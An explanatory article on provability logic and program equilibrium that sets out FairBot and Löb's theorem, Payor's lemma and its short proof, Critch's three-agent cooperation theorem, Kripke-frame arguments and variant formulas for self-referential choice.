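# Payor's lemma and self-referential choice: how proof-based agents can act without Löb's theorem

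## Agents that act on proofs, and the loop they create

A proof-based agent is a program that decides what to do by looking for formal proofs. It takes an action if it finds a proof of a sentence that would justify it, and otherwise takes a default action. Logicians and decision theorists use such agents as a simplified model of a reasoner that acts only on what it can establish. The agent's action depends on which sentences are provable, but which sentences are provable often depends on the agent's action. The usual way to resolve this circularity is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Payor's lemma, a shorter result by James Payor, is an alternative for agents whose rule for acting already refers to their own choice.

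### Two programs that read each other

The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so the textbook advice is to defect. But if both players follow it, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

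Now suppose the players are computer programs, and each receives the other's source code before it answers. The textbook argument varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed. A program that reads its opponent's code can make its own move depend on that code, so the argument no longer works as it stands. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the setting to the economist Ken Binmore, who described it in the 1980s and still thought cooperation irrational. In the same decade, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. CliqueBot cooperates with its copies and never scores 0 points, but two CliqueBots that differ in a single variable name will defect against each other.

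A better agent would respond to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is simulation, in which the agent runs the opponent on the agent's own code and copies the output. This works against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. It fails when two simulators meet, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever, so neither returns an answer.

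Randomness can end the regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a program of Caspar Oesterheld's that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε levels on average. The drawback is that the program cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time, but it can play against programs too opaque for anyone to prove much about.

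Programs can use proofs instead of simulations. A proof can establish what a program will output without running it, just as you can show that a sum of even numbers is even without adding them up. Andrew Critch, whose posts made Payor's lemma known, argues in *acausal normalcy* (2023) that this is more efficient, because nested arguments avoid the stack overflows (crashes from too many levels of unfinished calls) that nested simulations run into. Each program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperate only if it finds one.

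The reasoning is still circular. To prove that the second program cooperates, one has to show that it finds a proof that the first cooperates. That in turn requires showing that the first finds a proof that the second cooperates. The programs need not run forever this time, since each can check every proof up to some length and then stop. But it is unclear whether there is any proof to find, because "both cooperate" and "both defect" both seem to fit the description of the two programs.

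### Provability as an operator

Settling the question requires a language that can describe programs, proofs and claims about proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode every sentence and every proof as a number, so "some number encodes a proof of x" is a sentence of arithmetic, written □x. Programs can also be encoded as numbers, so "this program outputs *cooperate* when its input is that program" is a sentence of arithmetic too, and PA may or may not prove it.

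The notation ⊢x means that PA proves x. This is a remark about PA from the outside, whereas □x is a sentence within PA and can appear as part of longer sentences. The symbols →, ↔, ∧ and ¬ stand for "if … then", "exactly when", "and" and "not", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Three principles govern □:

- Necessitation: if ⊢x, then ⊢□x. Anyone who has a finished proof can check it line by line, and the check is a calculation that PA can reproduce.
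- Distributivity: ⊢□(x→y) → (□x→□y). A proof of "if x then y", followed by a proof of x, gives a proof of y.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢□x → □□x. Whatever is provable is provably provable. This is necessitation again, but as a sentence that PA proves about all proofs at once.

If ⊢x→y, then necessitation gives ⊢□(x→y), and distributivity turns this into ⊢□x→□y. This derived rule, called monotonicity, lets us put a box on both sides of any implication that PA proves.

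The list does not include □x→x, the principle that if x is provable, then x is true. Everyone who trusts PA believes every instance of this principle, but PA does not prove them all. Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances PA proves.

A Kripke model can show how □x holds where x fails. It consists of "possible worlds", arrows between some of them, and a specification of which basic sentences hold at each world. The sentence □x holds at a world if x holds at every world its arrows lead to. Take three worlds, w, u and v, with arrows from w to u, from u to v, and from w to v, and let the sentence p hold only at v. The only arrow from u leads to v, so □p holds at u although p does not. One of the arrows from w leads to u, where p fails, so □p fails at w. No arrow leaves v, so there is no world where x could fail to make □x false at v. Every sentence of the form □x therefore holds at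 v, even □⊥.

Two conditions on the arrows make these models fit provability. First, the arrows must be transitive, as they are here, which means that if one can get from w to v in two steps, there is also a direct arrow from w to v. This makes internal necessitation hold at every world. Second, no path along the arrows may go on forever, which also rules out an arrow from a world to itself. Logicians call the resulting modal logic GL, for Gödel and Löb. Any formula GL proves becomes a theorem of PA, whichever sentences of arithmetic replace its letters. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) suggests an informal reading for games between programs, in which the starting world is reality, the worlds one step away are a player's picture of its opponent, and the worlds beyond those are, within that picture, the opponent's picture of the player.

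The last tool is self-reference. A program that looks for a proof that "my opponent cooperates with me" has to contain a description of itself. It can do so with the technique used in quines, which are programs that print their own source code. A quine stores a template of its text with one gap in it, and an instruction to fill the gap with the template, so it doesn't have to store a complete copy of its text.

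The same trick works for sentences, where logicians call it the diagonal lemma. Let F be any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, and suppose all formulas with one blank are numbered. Let D be the formula "writing the number __ into the blank of the formula with that number produces a sentence with property F". D has its own number, d, and writing d into D's blank produces a sentence S. S is true exactly when the sentence produced by writing d into the blank of formula number d has property F. Formula number d is D, so that sentence is S itself. So for every expressible F, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the statement that S has F.

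### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it has the name FairBot. If A stands for "FairBot cooperates with this opponent" and B for "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", its definition is

A ↔ □B.

Put two FairBots against each other, perhaps written by different people in different languages, and the definitions give

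A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

These two lines are the loop. Löb's theorem resolves it.

**Löb's theorem.** If ⊢□P→P, then ⊢P.

In words, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Most people find this surprising on first meeting it, since the hypothesis looks like a harmless statement of confidence in one's own proofs. The demonstration begins by applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if this sentence is provable, then P". That gives a sentence Ψ for which

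⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ→P).

Suppose now that ⊢□P→P. Then:

1. ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ→P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ→P), by monotonicity from line 1.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ→□P), by distributivity on the right-hand side of line 2.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □Ψ → P, from line 5 and the hypothesis ⊢□P→P.
7. ⊢ Ψ, because line 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for Ψ.
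8. ⊢ □Ψ, by necessitation from line 7.
9. ⊢ P, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 6. The other steps rely on Ψ and the three principles. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is ⊥. If PA proved □⊥→⊥, which amounts to proving its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that it is consistent.

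To apply the theorem to the two FairBots, let P be A∧B, the sentence that both cooperate. A proof of A∧B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so ⊢□(A∧B) → (□A∧□B). By the two definitions, □A gives B and □B gives A. Hence ⊢□(A∧B) → (A∧B), which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, and therefore ⊢A∧B. PA thus proves that both programs cooperate, and they do, because each one finds a proof that the other cooperates.

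If the two FairBots are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, and the loop reduces to x ↔ □x. A sentence equivalent to its own provability is called a Henkin sentence, after the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether such sentences are provable. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability. The form of a Henkin sentence doesn't seem to decide whether it is true, because it is true if provable and false if not, and neither case contradicts itself. Löb answered Henkin's question in his paper. One direction of the equivalence is □x→x, so ⊢x by Löb's theorem.

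Kripke models give a second way to see the result. Suppose A↔□B and B↔□A hold at every world of a model with finitely many worlds and no infinite paths. At a world without outgoing arrows, □A and □B both hold because there is no reachable world where A or B fails, so A and B hold there too. If a world's arrows reach only worlds of that kind, then A and B hold at every world it reaches, so □A and □B hold at the world itself, and again A and B follow. Because every path ends, repeating this step backwards through the model shows that A and B hold at every world.

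The working-backwards argument also shows why two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection seems equally possible. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, and defects otherwise. Every boxed sentence is true in the bottom worlds, so both FairBots cooperate there. If the programs instead defected exactly when they could prove the other's defection, the same reasoning would make both defect.

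If endless paths are allowed, mutual defection is compatible with the two definitions and with necessitation, distributivity and internal necessitation. Take a single world with an arrow to itself, and let A and B both be false there. Then □A and □B are also false, so both definitions hold. The arrows are transitive, so the three principles hold too. The sentence Ψ excludes mutual defection. Because the world's only arrow leads back to itself, □Ψ has the same truth value as Ψ, so with P false the equivalence Ψ↔(□Ψ→P) would make Ψ true exactly when it is false. No such sentence can exist in this model. In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma guarantees that one does exist, and this extra fact forces the two programs to cooperate.

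### What the 2014 paper established

The theorem about two FairBots is older than the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues that made it well known. They credit it to Vladimir Slepnev, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter workshop version of their work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, dates his unpublished draft to 2012. Barasz and colleagues put the result into a general theory and worked out how far it applies.

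The result also holds for FairBots whose code is not identical. The proof uses only the definition of FairBot, so the two programs can differ in programming language, in how they encode sentences as numbers, and even in formal system. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and another that searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both include everything PA proves, and PA proves that the two programs cooperate.

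FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. If FairBot cooperates, then □B is true, so PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so the opponent does cooperate. This guarantee depends on soundness, and the FairBot that assumes PA to be inconsistent can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction. That FairBot can prove from its own axiom that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, but the opponent in fact defects.

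More generally, Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler agents, and a formula with boxes describes this dependence. Two such agents produce a pair of equations like A↔□B and B↔□A. Self-referential equations can have several solutions or none, but when every mention of a move is inside a box, there is exactly one solution in GL, up to provable equivalence. The outcome of a match therefore depends only on the two formulas, and the group wrote a program that calculates it from Kripke models. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs with the same behaviour differently if their texts differ.

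These agents have limitations. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it could score 3 by defecting, and the paper introduces a more elaborate agent, PrudentBot, that avoids this. No agent does best against every opponent, because for any agent X one can write an opponent that cooperates with everybody except X. The search for proofs also has to be long enough to succeed. Barasz and colleagues state that a FairBot limited to proofs of at most N steps still cooperates with itself if N is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, though they work out their results for unlimited search.

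They caution that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that even the limited versions might require intractably long computations. They say the theorems show that such cooperation is possible, but leave open whether it is practical for real agents.

### Payor's objection

James Payor, who works on AI safety and on programming languages for formal proof, admires this result, but on his website he calls the reliance on Löb's theorem "unsatisfying to me as a model of how the players make a 'choice'". He is also dissatisfied because he is working on notions of proof for which Löb's theorem does not hold, and FairBot's cooperation would not automatically carry over to them.

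The complaint about choice concerns how FairBots come to cooperate. A person deciding whether to cooperate would ordinarily ask "what will the other player do if I cooperate?", and cooperate if the answer is good. FairBot's condition, □B, is only that the opponent provably cooperates. When the opponent is another FairBot, a proof establishes both players' moves together, and neither program ever considers its own cooperation as an option with consequences. Payor would like the players to reason correctly about how their action bears on the opponent's, see that mutual cooperation is available, and choose it for that reason.

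The proof behind FairBot's rule, "cooperate when you can prove cooperation", looks unlike deliberation. That may not matter for FairBot as a strategy if the rule leads to good outcomes. It matters more for FairBot as an account of what deciding is, which is what interests Payor. His alternative is "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did".

Payor put the difference most concisely in a review comment under Critch's 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The comment appears to date from the LessWrong forum's retrospective review of its 2023 posts, whose voting results came out in February 2025. He is pleased that the "loop-breaking/choosing can be internalized" without using Löb's theorem, though he admits he hasn't had much success explaining why this matters.

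The proof above gives the remark a fairly definite meaning. FairBot refers to itself only to specify whom the opponent is playing against. The self-reference that breaks the loop is in Ψ, which is not part of either program. The person who proves Löb's theorem constructs Ψ, uses it for nine lines and then discards it. (A FairBot that searches through proofs may well come across Ψ inside the proof it finds, but its rule of action does not require Ψ.) The model with a single self-seeing world shows that Ψ or something equivalent is necessary, because the definitions of the two FairBots alone allow mutual defection.

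Internalising the choice moves that self-reference into the agent's own condition. In a 2026 comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor describes the general shape as a mechanism that checks whether the outcome would have some desired property if the mechanism activated, and activates if so. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition becomes □(□A→B), so the agent cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent cooperates if the agent's own cooperation is provable. The agent's move A therefore appears inside the condition that determines A. Critch's post describes the same feature, noting that the sentence of interest already has the self-validating structure that Löb's proof needs an auxiliary sentence to obtain.

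## Payor's lemma: cooperation without Löb's theorem

Payor's lemma is about a sentence x that follows from a boxed statement about x itself.

**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢□(□x→x)→x, then ⊢x.

Löb's theorem reaches the same conclusion from ⊢□x→x. Payor's lemma puts that implication inside a box and requires x to follow from the result. The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x→x). This is a tautology, since if x is true, then so is any "if … then x".
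2. ⊢ □x → □(□x→x), by monotonicity from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x→x) → x, which is the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x, by chaining lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x→x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so in PA one could stop there and cite the theorem. Payor's proof doesn't need it because it uses line 3 twice. The first use gives line 4. Necessitation then gives the boxed form of line 4, which is the antecedent of line 3, so applying line 3 again gives x.

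Besides ordinary propositional logic, the proof uses only necessitation and monotonicity. It uses neither internal necessitation nor an auxiliary sentence like Löb's Ψ. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, points out that the lemma therefore holds in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, and so in all the stronger ones. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Abram Demski weakens K by replacing its distributivity with monotonicity, which he calls weak distributivity, and the proof still works. He did this because belief above a fixed probability obeys monotonicity but not full distributivity.

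The model with one world and an arrow from that world to itself shows that Payor's hypothesis is stronger than Löb's. Let x be false there. Then □x is false too, so Löb's hypothesis, □x→x, is true. Because the arrow leads only to this world, □(□x→x) is also true. Payor's hypothesis, □(□x→x)→x, is therefore false, which rules the model out directly. The proof of Löb's theorem uses Ψ to rule it out.

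Critch's post originally assumed the two-way version, ⊢□(□x→x)↔x, and he later noticed that the proof uses only one direction. The two-way version describes a program that acts exactly when it can prove □x→x. Critch likes to write the arrows backwards, as x←□(x←□x), because the formula then looks like a line of code that assigns a value to x.

### Critch's theorem for three agents

Critch uses the lemma to prove that a whole group cooperates. He states the result for three agents, though the same argument works for any number. Let A, B and C say that the respective agents cooperate, and let E be A∧B∧C, which says that everyone does. Each agent searches for proofs in its own formal system, which can be PA or any extension of it. Write □_A x for "A's system proves x", and similarly for B and C, and let □_E x mean that all three systems prove x. The agents satisfy these conditions:

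⊢ □_A(□_E E→E) → A

⊢ □_B(□_E E→E) → B

⊢ □_C(□_E E→E) → C

So each agent cooperates if its own system proves this statement: if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates. Cooperation by the whole group follows in three steps.

1. ⊢ □_A(□_E E→E) ∧ □_B(□_E E→E) ∧ □_C(□_E E→E) → A∧B∧C, by combining the conditions.
2. ⊢ □_E(□_E E→E) → E, by the definitions of □_E and E.
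3. ⊢ E, by Payor's lemma, with E for x and □_E for □.

The last step requires □_E to obey the two rules that the lemma uses, and it does. If PA proves x, then every extension of PA proves x, and PA can prove this, which gives ⊢□_E x. If PA proves x→y, any proof of x in one of the three systems extends to a proof of y in that system, which gives ⊢□_E x→□_E y. The argument doesn't need □_E to describe a single formal system, but *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* notes that it does if each agent's system adds only finitely many axioms to PA. The combined system then adds one axiom to PA, "A's axioms all hold, or B's all hold, or C's all hold", and a sentence follows from this exactly when it follows from each of the three sets.

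The agents can therefore differ in what they assume, like the FairBots of Barasz and colleagues. Each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □_E E→E. Line 4 of the lemma's proof here becomes ⊢□_E E→E, so PA proves this sentence. Each agent's system therefore proves it too, and all the searches succeed. The agents' cooperation follows from the success of their searches, so we don't have to trust PA's theorem E to conclude that they cooperate.

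Each condition requires an agent to cooperate in certain cases but allows it to cooperate in others too. A program that always cooperates therefore satisfies its condition and can belong to the group. The theorem does not apply if any member breaks its condition, for example by always defecting.

Critch also mentions a different set of strategies under which all three agents provably cooperate. He prefers the version above because the other proof is longer, since it has A thinking about what B thinks about what C thinks, and so on. With □_E, each agent considers one question about the group as a whole.

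### The lemma in ordinary language

Critch explains the lemma in terms of group cooperation. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and read □x as "the group verifies that it will cooperate". Then □x→x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Not every group has this property, because a verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. The lemma's hypothesis is that if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it will cooperate.

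In these terms, the proof runs as follows. A group that cooperates is trustworthy, because its cooperation makes the implication true. So if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it can also verify that it is trustworthy. By assumption, the group cooperates if it has verified that it is trustworthy, so it also cooperates if it has verified that it will cooperate. That is the definition of being trustworthy, so we have proved that the group is trustworthy. If the group can follow this proof, it has verified its own trustworthiness and therefore cooperates.

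An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a group that can never verify its own cooperation is "trustworthy" in this narrow sense, however badly its members behave. The box around the implication prevents the agents from cooperating on that basis alone, because each agent needs a proof that the group is trustworthy.

*Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), also by Demski, uses slightly different terms that make the relation between the two results clearer. Demski calls □x belief, □x→x reliability and □(□x→x) trust. Line 2 of Payor's proof is the implication from belief to trust. Demski calls this the trivial case, because anyone who has proved x can immediately prove that x follows from anything, including □x. Löb's theorem, written as a single formula, is □(□x→x)→□x, the implication from trust to belief. Both implications hold in PA, so trust and belief are equivalent there.

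Payor's lemma needs only the trivial direction, from belief to trust. This is an advantage outside formal proof, where a person can trust that their opinion about x is accurate and still think x is unlikely. However, someone has to arrange for trust to bring about x, and the agents' decision rule does this. Demski describes two strategies for getting a good outcome. One, based on Löb's theorem, is to make belief in the outcome lead to it, and the other, based on Payor's lemma, is to make trust lead to it.

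Neither result requires the outcome to be good. If x stands for "everyone defects" instead of "everyone cooperates", agents with the corresponding rule will provably defect. A commenter under Demski's post therefore objects to calling □x→x "reliability". If x is bad, a disposition to bring x about whenever one believes it is a kind of fatalism, and an agent would do better without it. The commenter proposes the name "hope for x" instead, since an agent should have this disposition only towards outcomes it endorses.

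The same commenter compares Payor's lemma to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on the condition that enough others pledge too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, because no signer risks paying for a project that fails. In this comparison, an agent that adopts the rule in Critch's theorem signs the contract, and the lemma guarantees that if everyone signs, the project is funded. The comparison fits the logic well because each agent controls only its own part of E and needs some assurance about the others before it has reason to play that part.

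### The proof in possible worlds

Kripke models give a second, even shorter proof of the lemma. Suppose □(□x→x)→x holds at every world of a model, but x fails at some world u. Then □(□x→x) also fails at u, so u has an arrow to a world v where □x→x fails. This means □x holds at v but x does not.

Since x fails at v, the same step gives an arrow from v to a world w where □x holds and x fails. But □x holds at v, so x holds at every world that v has an arrow to, including w. This is a contradiction, so no world like u exists.

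The argument assumes nothing about the arrows, which need not be transitive and may form infinite paths or loops. It also uses the hypothesis only at u and v. Therefore, in K, x follows from the hypothesis and its boxed version. If PA proves the hypothesis, it also proves the boxed version by necessitation, so the argument about worlds carries over to arithmetic.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, by a writer who uses the name transhumanist_atom_understander, applies this method to a match between two Payor-style agents. Their definitions are

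A ↔ □(□A→B) and B ↔ □(□B→A).

Suppose that A defects at the starting world, w₀. By A's definition, there is an arrow from w₀ to a world w₁ where □A→B fails, so at w₁ A provably cooperates and B defects. Since B defects at w₁, B's definition gives an arrow from w₁ to a world w₂ where B provably cooperates and A defects. But A's cooperation is provable at w₁, so A cooperates at w₂. This contradiction shows that A cooperates at w₀, and swapping A and B in the argument shows that B does too.

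The worlds can be read as one player's picture of the other. At w₁, A assumes that its own cooperation is provable and imagines what B would do. At w₂, the imagined B imagines A in turn. This doesn't continue endlessly, as it ordinarily would, because A's assumption already settles what the imagined B will find when it looks at A. Payor describes the idea behind his lemma similarly, as looking at what your opponent is thinking while assuming that whenever your opponent checks whether you cooperate, the answer is yes.

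According to transhumanist_atom_understander, stopping there matches how people think about such problems. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a reliable predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending on what it expects the player to choose. People working through the problem consider how the predictor models them, and usually go no deeper.

One possible objection is that A is imagining the wrong match. At w₁ the opponent faces a player whose cooperation is already certain, which looks like a match against CooperateBot, and how B treats CooperateBot should not matter to A. The post's author raises this objection in the comments and finds it troubling. Payor replies that he thinks of the imagined opponent as having a full description of A, along with a shortcut proof that A cooperates with this particular opponent. The shortcut does not apply if the opponent instead runs A against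 some other program, such as DefectBot. This partly answers the objection, because the assumption concerns A's move in one match and so does not turn A into CooperateBot everywhere. Within that match, though, A's test still treats A's own cooperation as given.

### Fairness as a reply to betrayal

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) gives a plain-language version of the proof about two agents. It relies on the idea of betrayal, where a player defects even though there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. In symbols, B betrays A when □A is true and B is false. A Payor-style agent cooperates exactly when it can prove that this betrayal does not happen.

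A Payor-style agent never betrays anyone. Suppose you are such an agent and there is a proof that your opponent cooperates with you. Then there is also a proof that your opponent does not betray you, since betraying you would require defecting. You cooperate because of that proof, so you do not betray your opponent. An opponent who knows what kind of agent you are can follow this reasoning, conclude that you will not betray them, and cooperate. You can reason about your opponent in the same way.

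In symbols, the tautology A→(□B→A) gives ⊢□A→□(□B→A) by monotonicity, and B's definition turns the right-hand side into B. So ⊢□A→B, meaning that B does not betray A. Necessitation gives ⊢□(□A→B), which is A's condition for cooperating, so ⊢A. Exchanging the letters gives ⊢B. If A and B are the same sentence x, this becomes the proof of Payor's lemma. The lemma is thus the case in which an agent meets its exact copy, and the proof for agents with different code needs no additional logical rules.

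A comment under the post treats the worlds as days. Only the day before is accessible from each day, so "provably" becomes "yesterday". Suppose we are both fair players and you defect today. Then I must have betrayed you yesterday, meaning that I defected even though you had cooperated two days ago. Since I am fair, my defection means that you betrayed me two days ago, so you defected that day. But then you cooperated and defected on the same day, which is impossible.

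On this reading, the original FairBot, whose rule is A↔□B, plays tit-for-tat, doing today whatever its opponent did yesterday. Two tit-for-tat players can defect forever if the past has no first day, since each defection answers an earlier one. Payor-style agents cannot get stuck like this, because such an agent defects only if its opponent defected yesterday *and* the agent itself cooperated the day before that. In an endless history of mutual defection, neither agent ever cooperated, so both would cooperate today. The days are only an illustration, because provability is transitive, unlike the relation between a day and the day before it.

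### What the counts of lines and worlds measure

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for a proof of cooperation through Payor's lemma, against about 18 for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem, so he calls his approach roughly three times as efficient. In the Kripke-frames post, transhumanist_atom_understander instead measures how far one must go from the starting world before a contradiction appears. This depth is two for the Payor-style agents and four for the original FairBot.

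Critch's figure depends on whether the count includes the proof of Löb's theorem. Mathematicians prove the theorem once and cite it afterwards, so they need the extra lines only once. A program that searches for proofs from the axioms has to derive those lines every time, so the shorter proof reduces its work. But the number of lines is a poor measure of that work. The necessitation step in Payor's proof is one line, but it stands for a statement of arithmetic that a certain proof exists, and proving that statement from the axioms requires encoding the earlier proof as a number and checking it. Cutting the number of lines to a third therefore need not cut the number of symbols to a third, let alone the search time.

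The number of worlds depends even more on the method. It comes from a tableau, a mechanical form of proof by contradiction. One writes down the premises and the negated conclusion, breaks them into their parts, and adds a new world whenever a sentence requires one, until every case ends in a contradiction. *How to read tableaux* (2026), a follow-up by the same writer, shows the tableau that gave the count of four worlds, for FairBot playing against itself, where the premise is x↔□x. According to the Kripke-frames post, the writer had to add Löb's auxiliary sentence to the premises by hand and disliked doing so.

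The original FairBot looks simpler when we argue backwards from the ends of the paths. If x fails at the starting world, then either that world or one reachable from it is the last on its path where x fails, and x↔□x gives a contradiction there. Because the arrows are transitive, this last world is at most one step from the start. By this measure, FairBot's cooperation with itself has a depth of one, compared with two for Payor's argument. However, the argument has to assume that paths end, and this assumption takes the place of Löb's theorem.

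The firmer difference is that Payor's lemma needs neither internal necessitation nor Ψ, nor any condition on the arrows to replace them. For agents that search for proofs in PA, PA provides all of these anyway, and they can be used to prove that Payor-style agents and FairBots are equivalent, as transhumanist_atom_understander accepted in July 2026. The weaker assumptions change which agents cooperate only under notions of belief for which Löb's theorem fails.

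## Ways to build the self-referential choice into an agent

The condition □(□A→B) is only one way to make an agent's choice refer to itself. Payor's general mechanism fires if its firing would bring about some goal G, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is usually the opponent's cooperation. If X is the sentence "the mechanism fires", the hard part is to express "if X were true, G would follow" as a formula.

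### Three formulas for "if I act, then G"

The most direct translation has no boxes:

X ↔ (X→G).

A sentence X that is equivalent to X→G gives rise to Curry's paradox. An English example is "if this sentence is true, then pigs can fly". If X were false, X→G would be true, because an implication with a false first half is true, and the equivalence would then make X true. So X must be true. Then X→G is also true, and G follows. This argument works for any G, so a sentence of this form would prove anything.

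PA therefore has no such sentence unless it already proves G. The diagonal lemma does not supply one, because it works only for properties that arithmetic can express, and the property needed here is "if this sentence is *true*, then G". Arithmetic can express provability but not truth. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor gives a more intuitive diagnosis, which is that the formula leaves out the model of consequences that the mechanism uses to make its choice. A box around the implication puts that model back:

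X ↔ □(X→G).

Now X is true exactly when X→G is provable. The diagonal lemma does provide such a sentence, and it avoids the paradox. If X is false, X→G is still true but need not be provable, so it doesn't follow that X is true.

This mechanism has a useful property, X→□X, which says that if it fires, it provably fires. The proof has three steps:

1. ⊢ X → □(X→G), by the definition of X.
2. ⊢ □(X→G) → □□(X→G), by internal necessitation.
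3. ⊢ □□(X→G) → □X, by monotonicity, since □(X→G) implies X.

Payor calls an action *legible* if others can prove that it happens. The same three steps work for any sentence equivalent to one of the form □*y*, so an agent whose whole rule is to cooperate exactly when a particular sentence is provable only cooperates legibly.

The remaining formula puts a second box inside the first:

X ↔ □(□X→G).

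Here the mechanism's hypothesis is that someone can prove X fires, rather than that X fires. Replacing X with A and G with B gives the Payor-style agent's rule.

Both boxed formulas use "if … then" as a crude stand-in for a real counterfactual. In a comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor calls A→B a "poor man's counterfactual" and notes that it becomes true whenever A defects. One might worry that an agent could prove that it will defect, conclude that A→B holds trivially, and cooperate for that reason. Another commenter had a similar worry that agents following the rule in Critch's theorem would also cooperate if they found a proof that no argument for cooperation exists. The commenter thought this was a self-destructive trait to build into anything.

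Neither case can arise if PA is consistent. If PA proved that X does not fire, it would prove X→G for every G, then □(X→G) by necessitation, and therefore that X does fire. Similarly, if PA proved that X is unprovable, it would prove □X→G, then □(□X→G), then X and finally □X, which contradicts the starting point. Payor reaches the same conclusion from Löb's theorem. He allows that the construction may work only because two oddities of provability cancel out, but he thinks the underlying idea is trustworthy and perhaps deserves a better formal treatment.

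### Choosing between the two boxed formulas

In his 2026 comments, Payor prefers X ↔ □(X→G), where the hypothesis X is the event the agent is deciding about. He calls the other formula, whose hypothesis is □X, a bit more brittle, because that hypothesis is only that somebody has a model in which X fires. He gives no example of it breaking, but the weak point is presumably that PA does not in general prove □X→X, so an agent that assumes □X cannot always conclude that X fires.

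Payor also explains that assuming □X is convenient because an opponent in these games reacts to what it can prove about the agent. If the agent assumes only X, it must still show that the opponent can tell that X holds. Assuming □X skips that step, which he suspects makes it something of a hack.

The assumptions this step needs depend on what implies G. Suppose first that G follows from a proof that X fires, so ⊢□X→G. For X ↔ □(□X→G), necessitation gives ⊢□(□X→G), so X fires. Applying necessitation again gives ⊢□X, and hence G. For X ↔ □(X→G), we must first derive ⊢X→G, which takes X→□X and therefore internal necessitation.

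Now suppose that G follows from the firing itself, so that ⊢X→G. Then X ↔ □(X→G) succeeds immediately by necessitation, while X ↔ □(□X→G) needs a slightly longer proof. Since X implies G, □X→X implies □X→G, and monotonicity gives ⊢□(□X→X)→□(□X→G). The right-hand side is equivalent to X, so ⊢□(□X→X)→X, and Payor's lemma yields ⊢X. The formula with □X therefore succeeds in both situations without internal necessitation, which makes it the less fragile of the two, at least for agents whose notion of proof may lack that principle.

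Payor originally arrived at □A→B by working out the steps an algorithm should take when it models its opponent, which had little to do with counting principles. It bothered him that the algorithm would detect its opponent checking whether A is provable, something the algorithm itself controls, and still take no shortcut. The shortcut is to assume □A, and he was surprised that provability logic could express it with reasonable results.

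Later in the same thread he wonders whether □A→B was a slight mistake and A→B would have been a better basis. A commenter disagrees because players in this tournament respond only to what they can prove about an action, so □A is what has consequences. The commenter argues that this holds even for decisions with no other player. The world contains an implementation of the agent, which acts when it finds a proof that the action is right, so the consequences still depend on whether a proof exists. The commenter admits that this is a model of considered decisions, made with a notebook and plenty of time, and that people mostly just do things. The commenter's one reservation is that the condition may also need to assume consistency, since an implementation might otherwise find a contradiction before it finds the intended proof.

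The disagreement is partly about the formula's purpose. As a rule for agents that read each other's code, □A→B matches what the opponent responds to and needs weaker logic. Payor doubts it as a description of how an agent chooses, where one would expect the agent to consider its action rather than other people's knowledge of it.

### One agent chooses and the other responds

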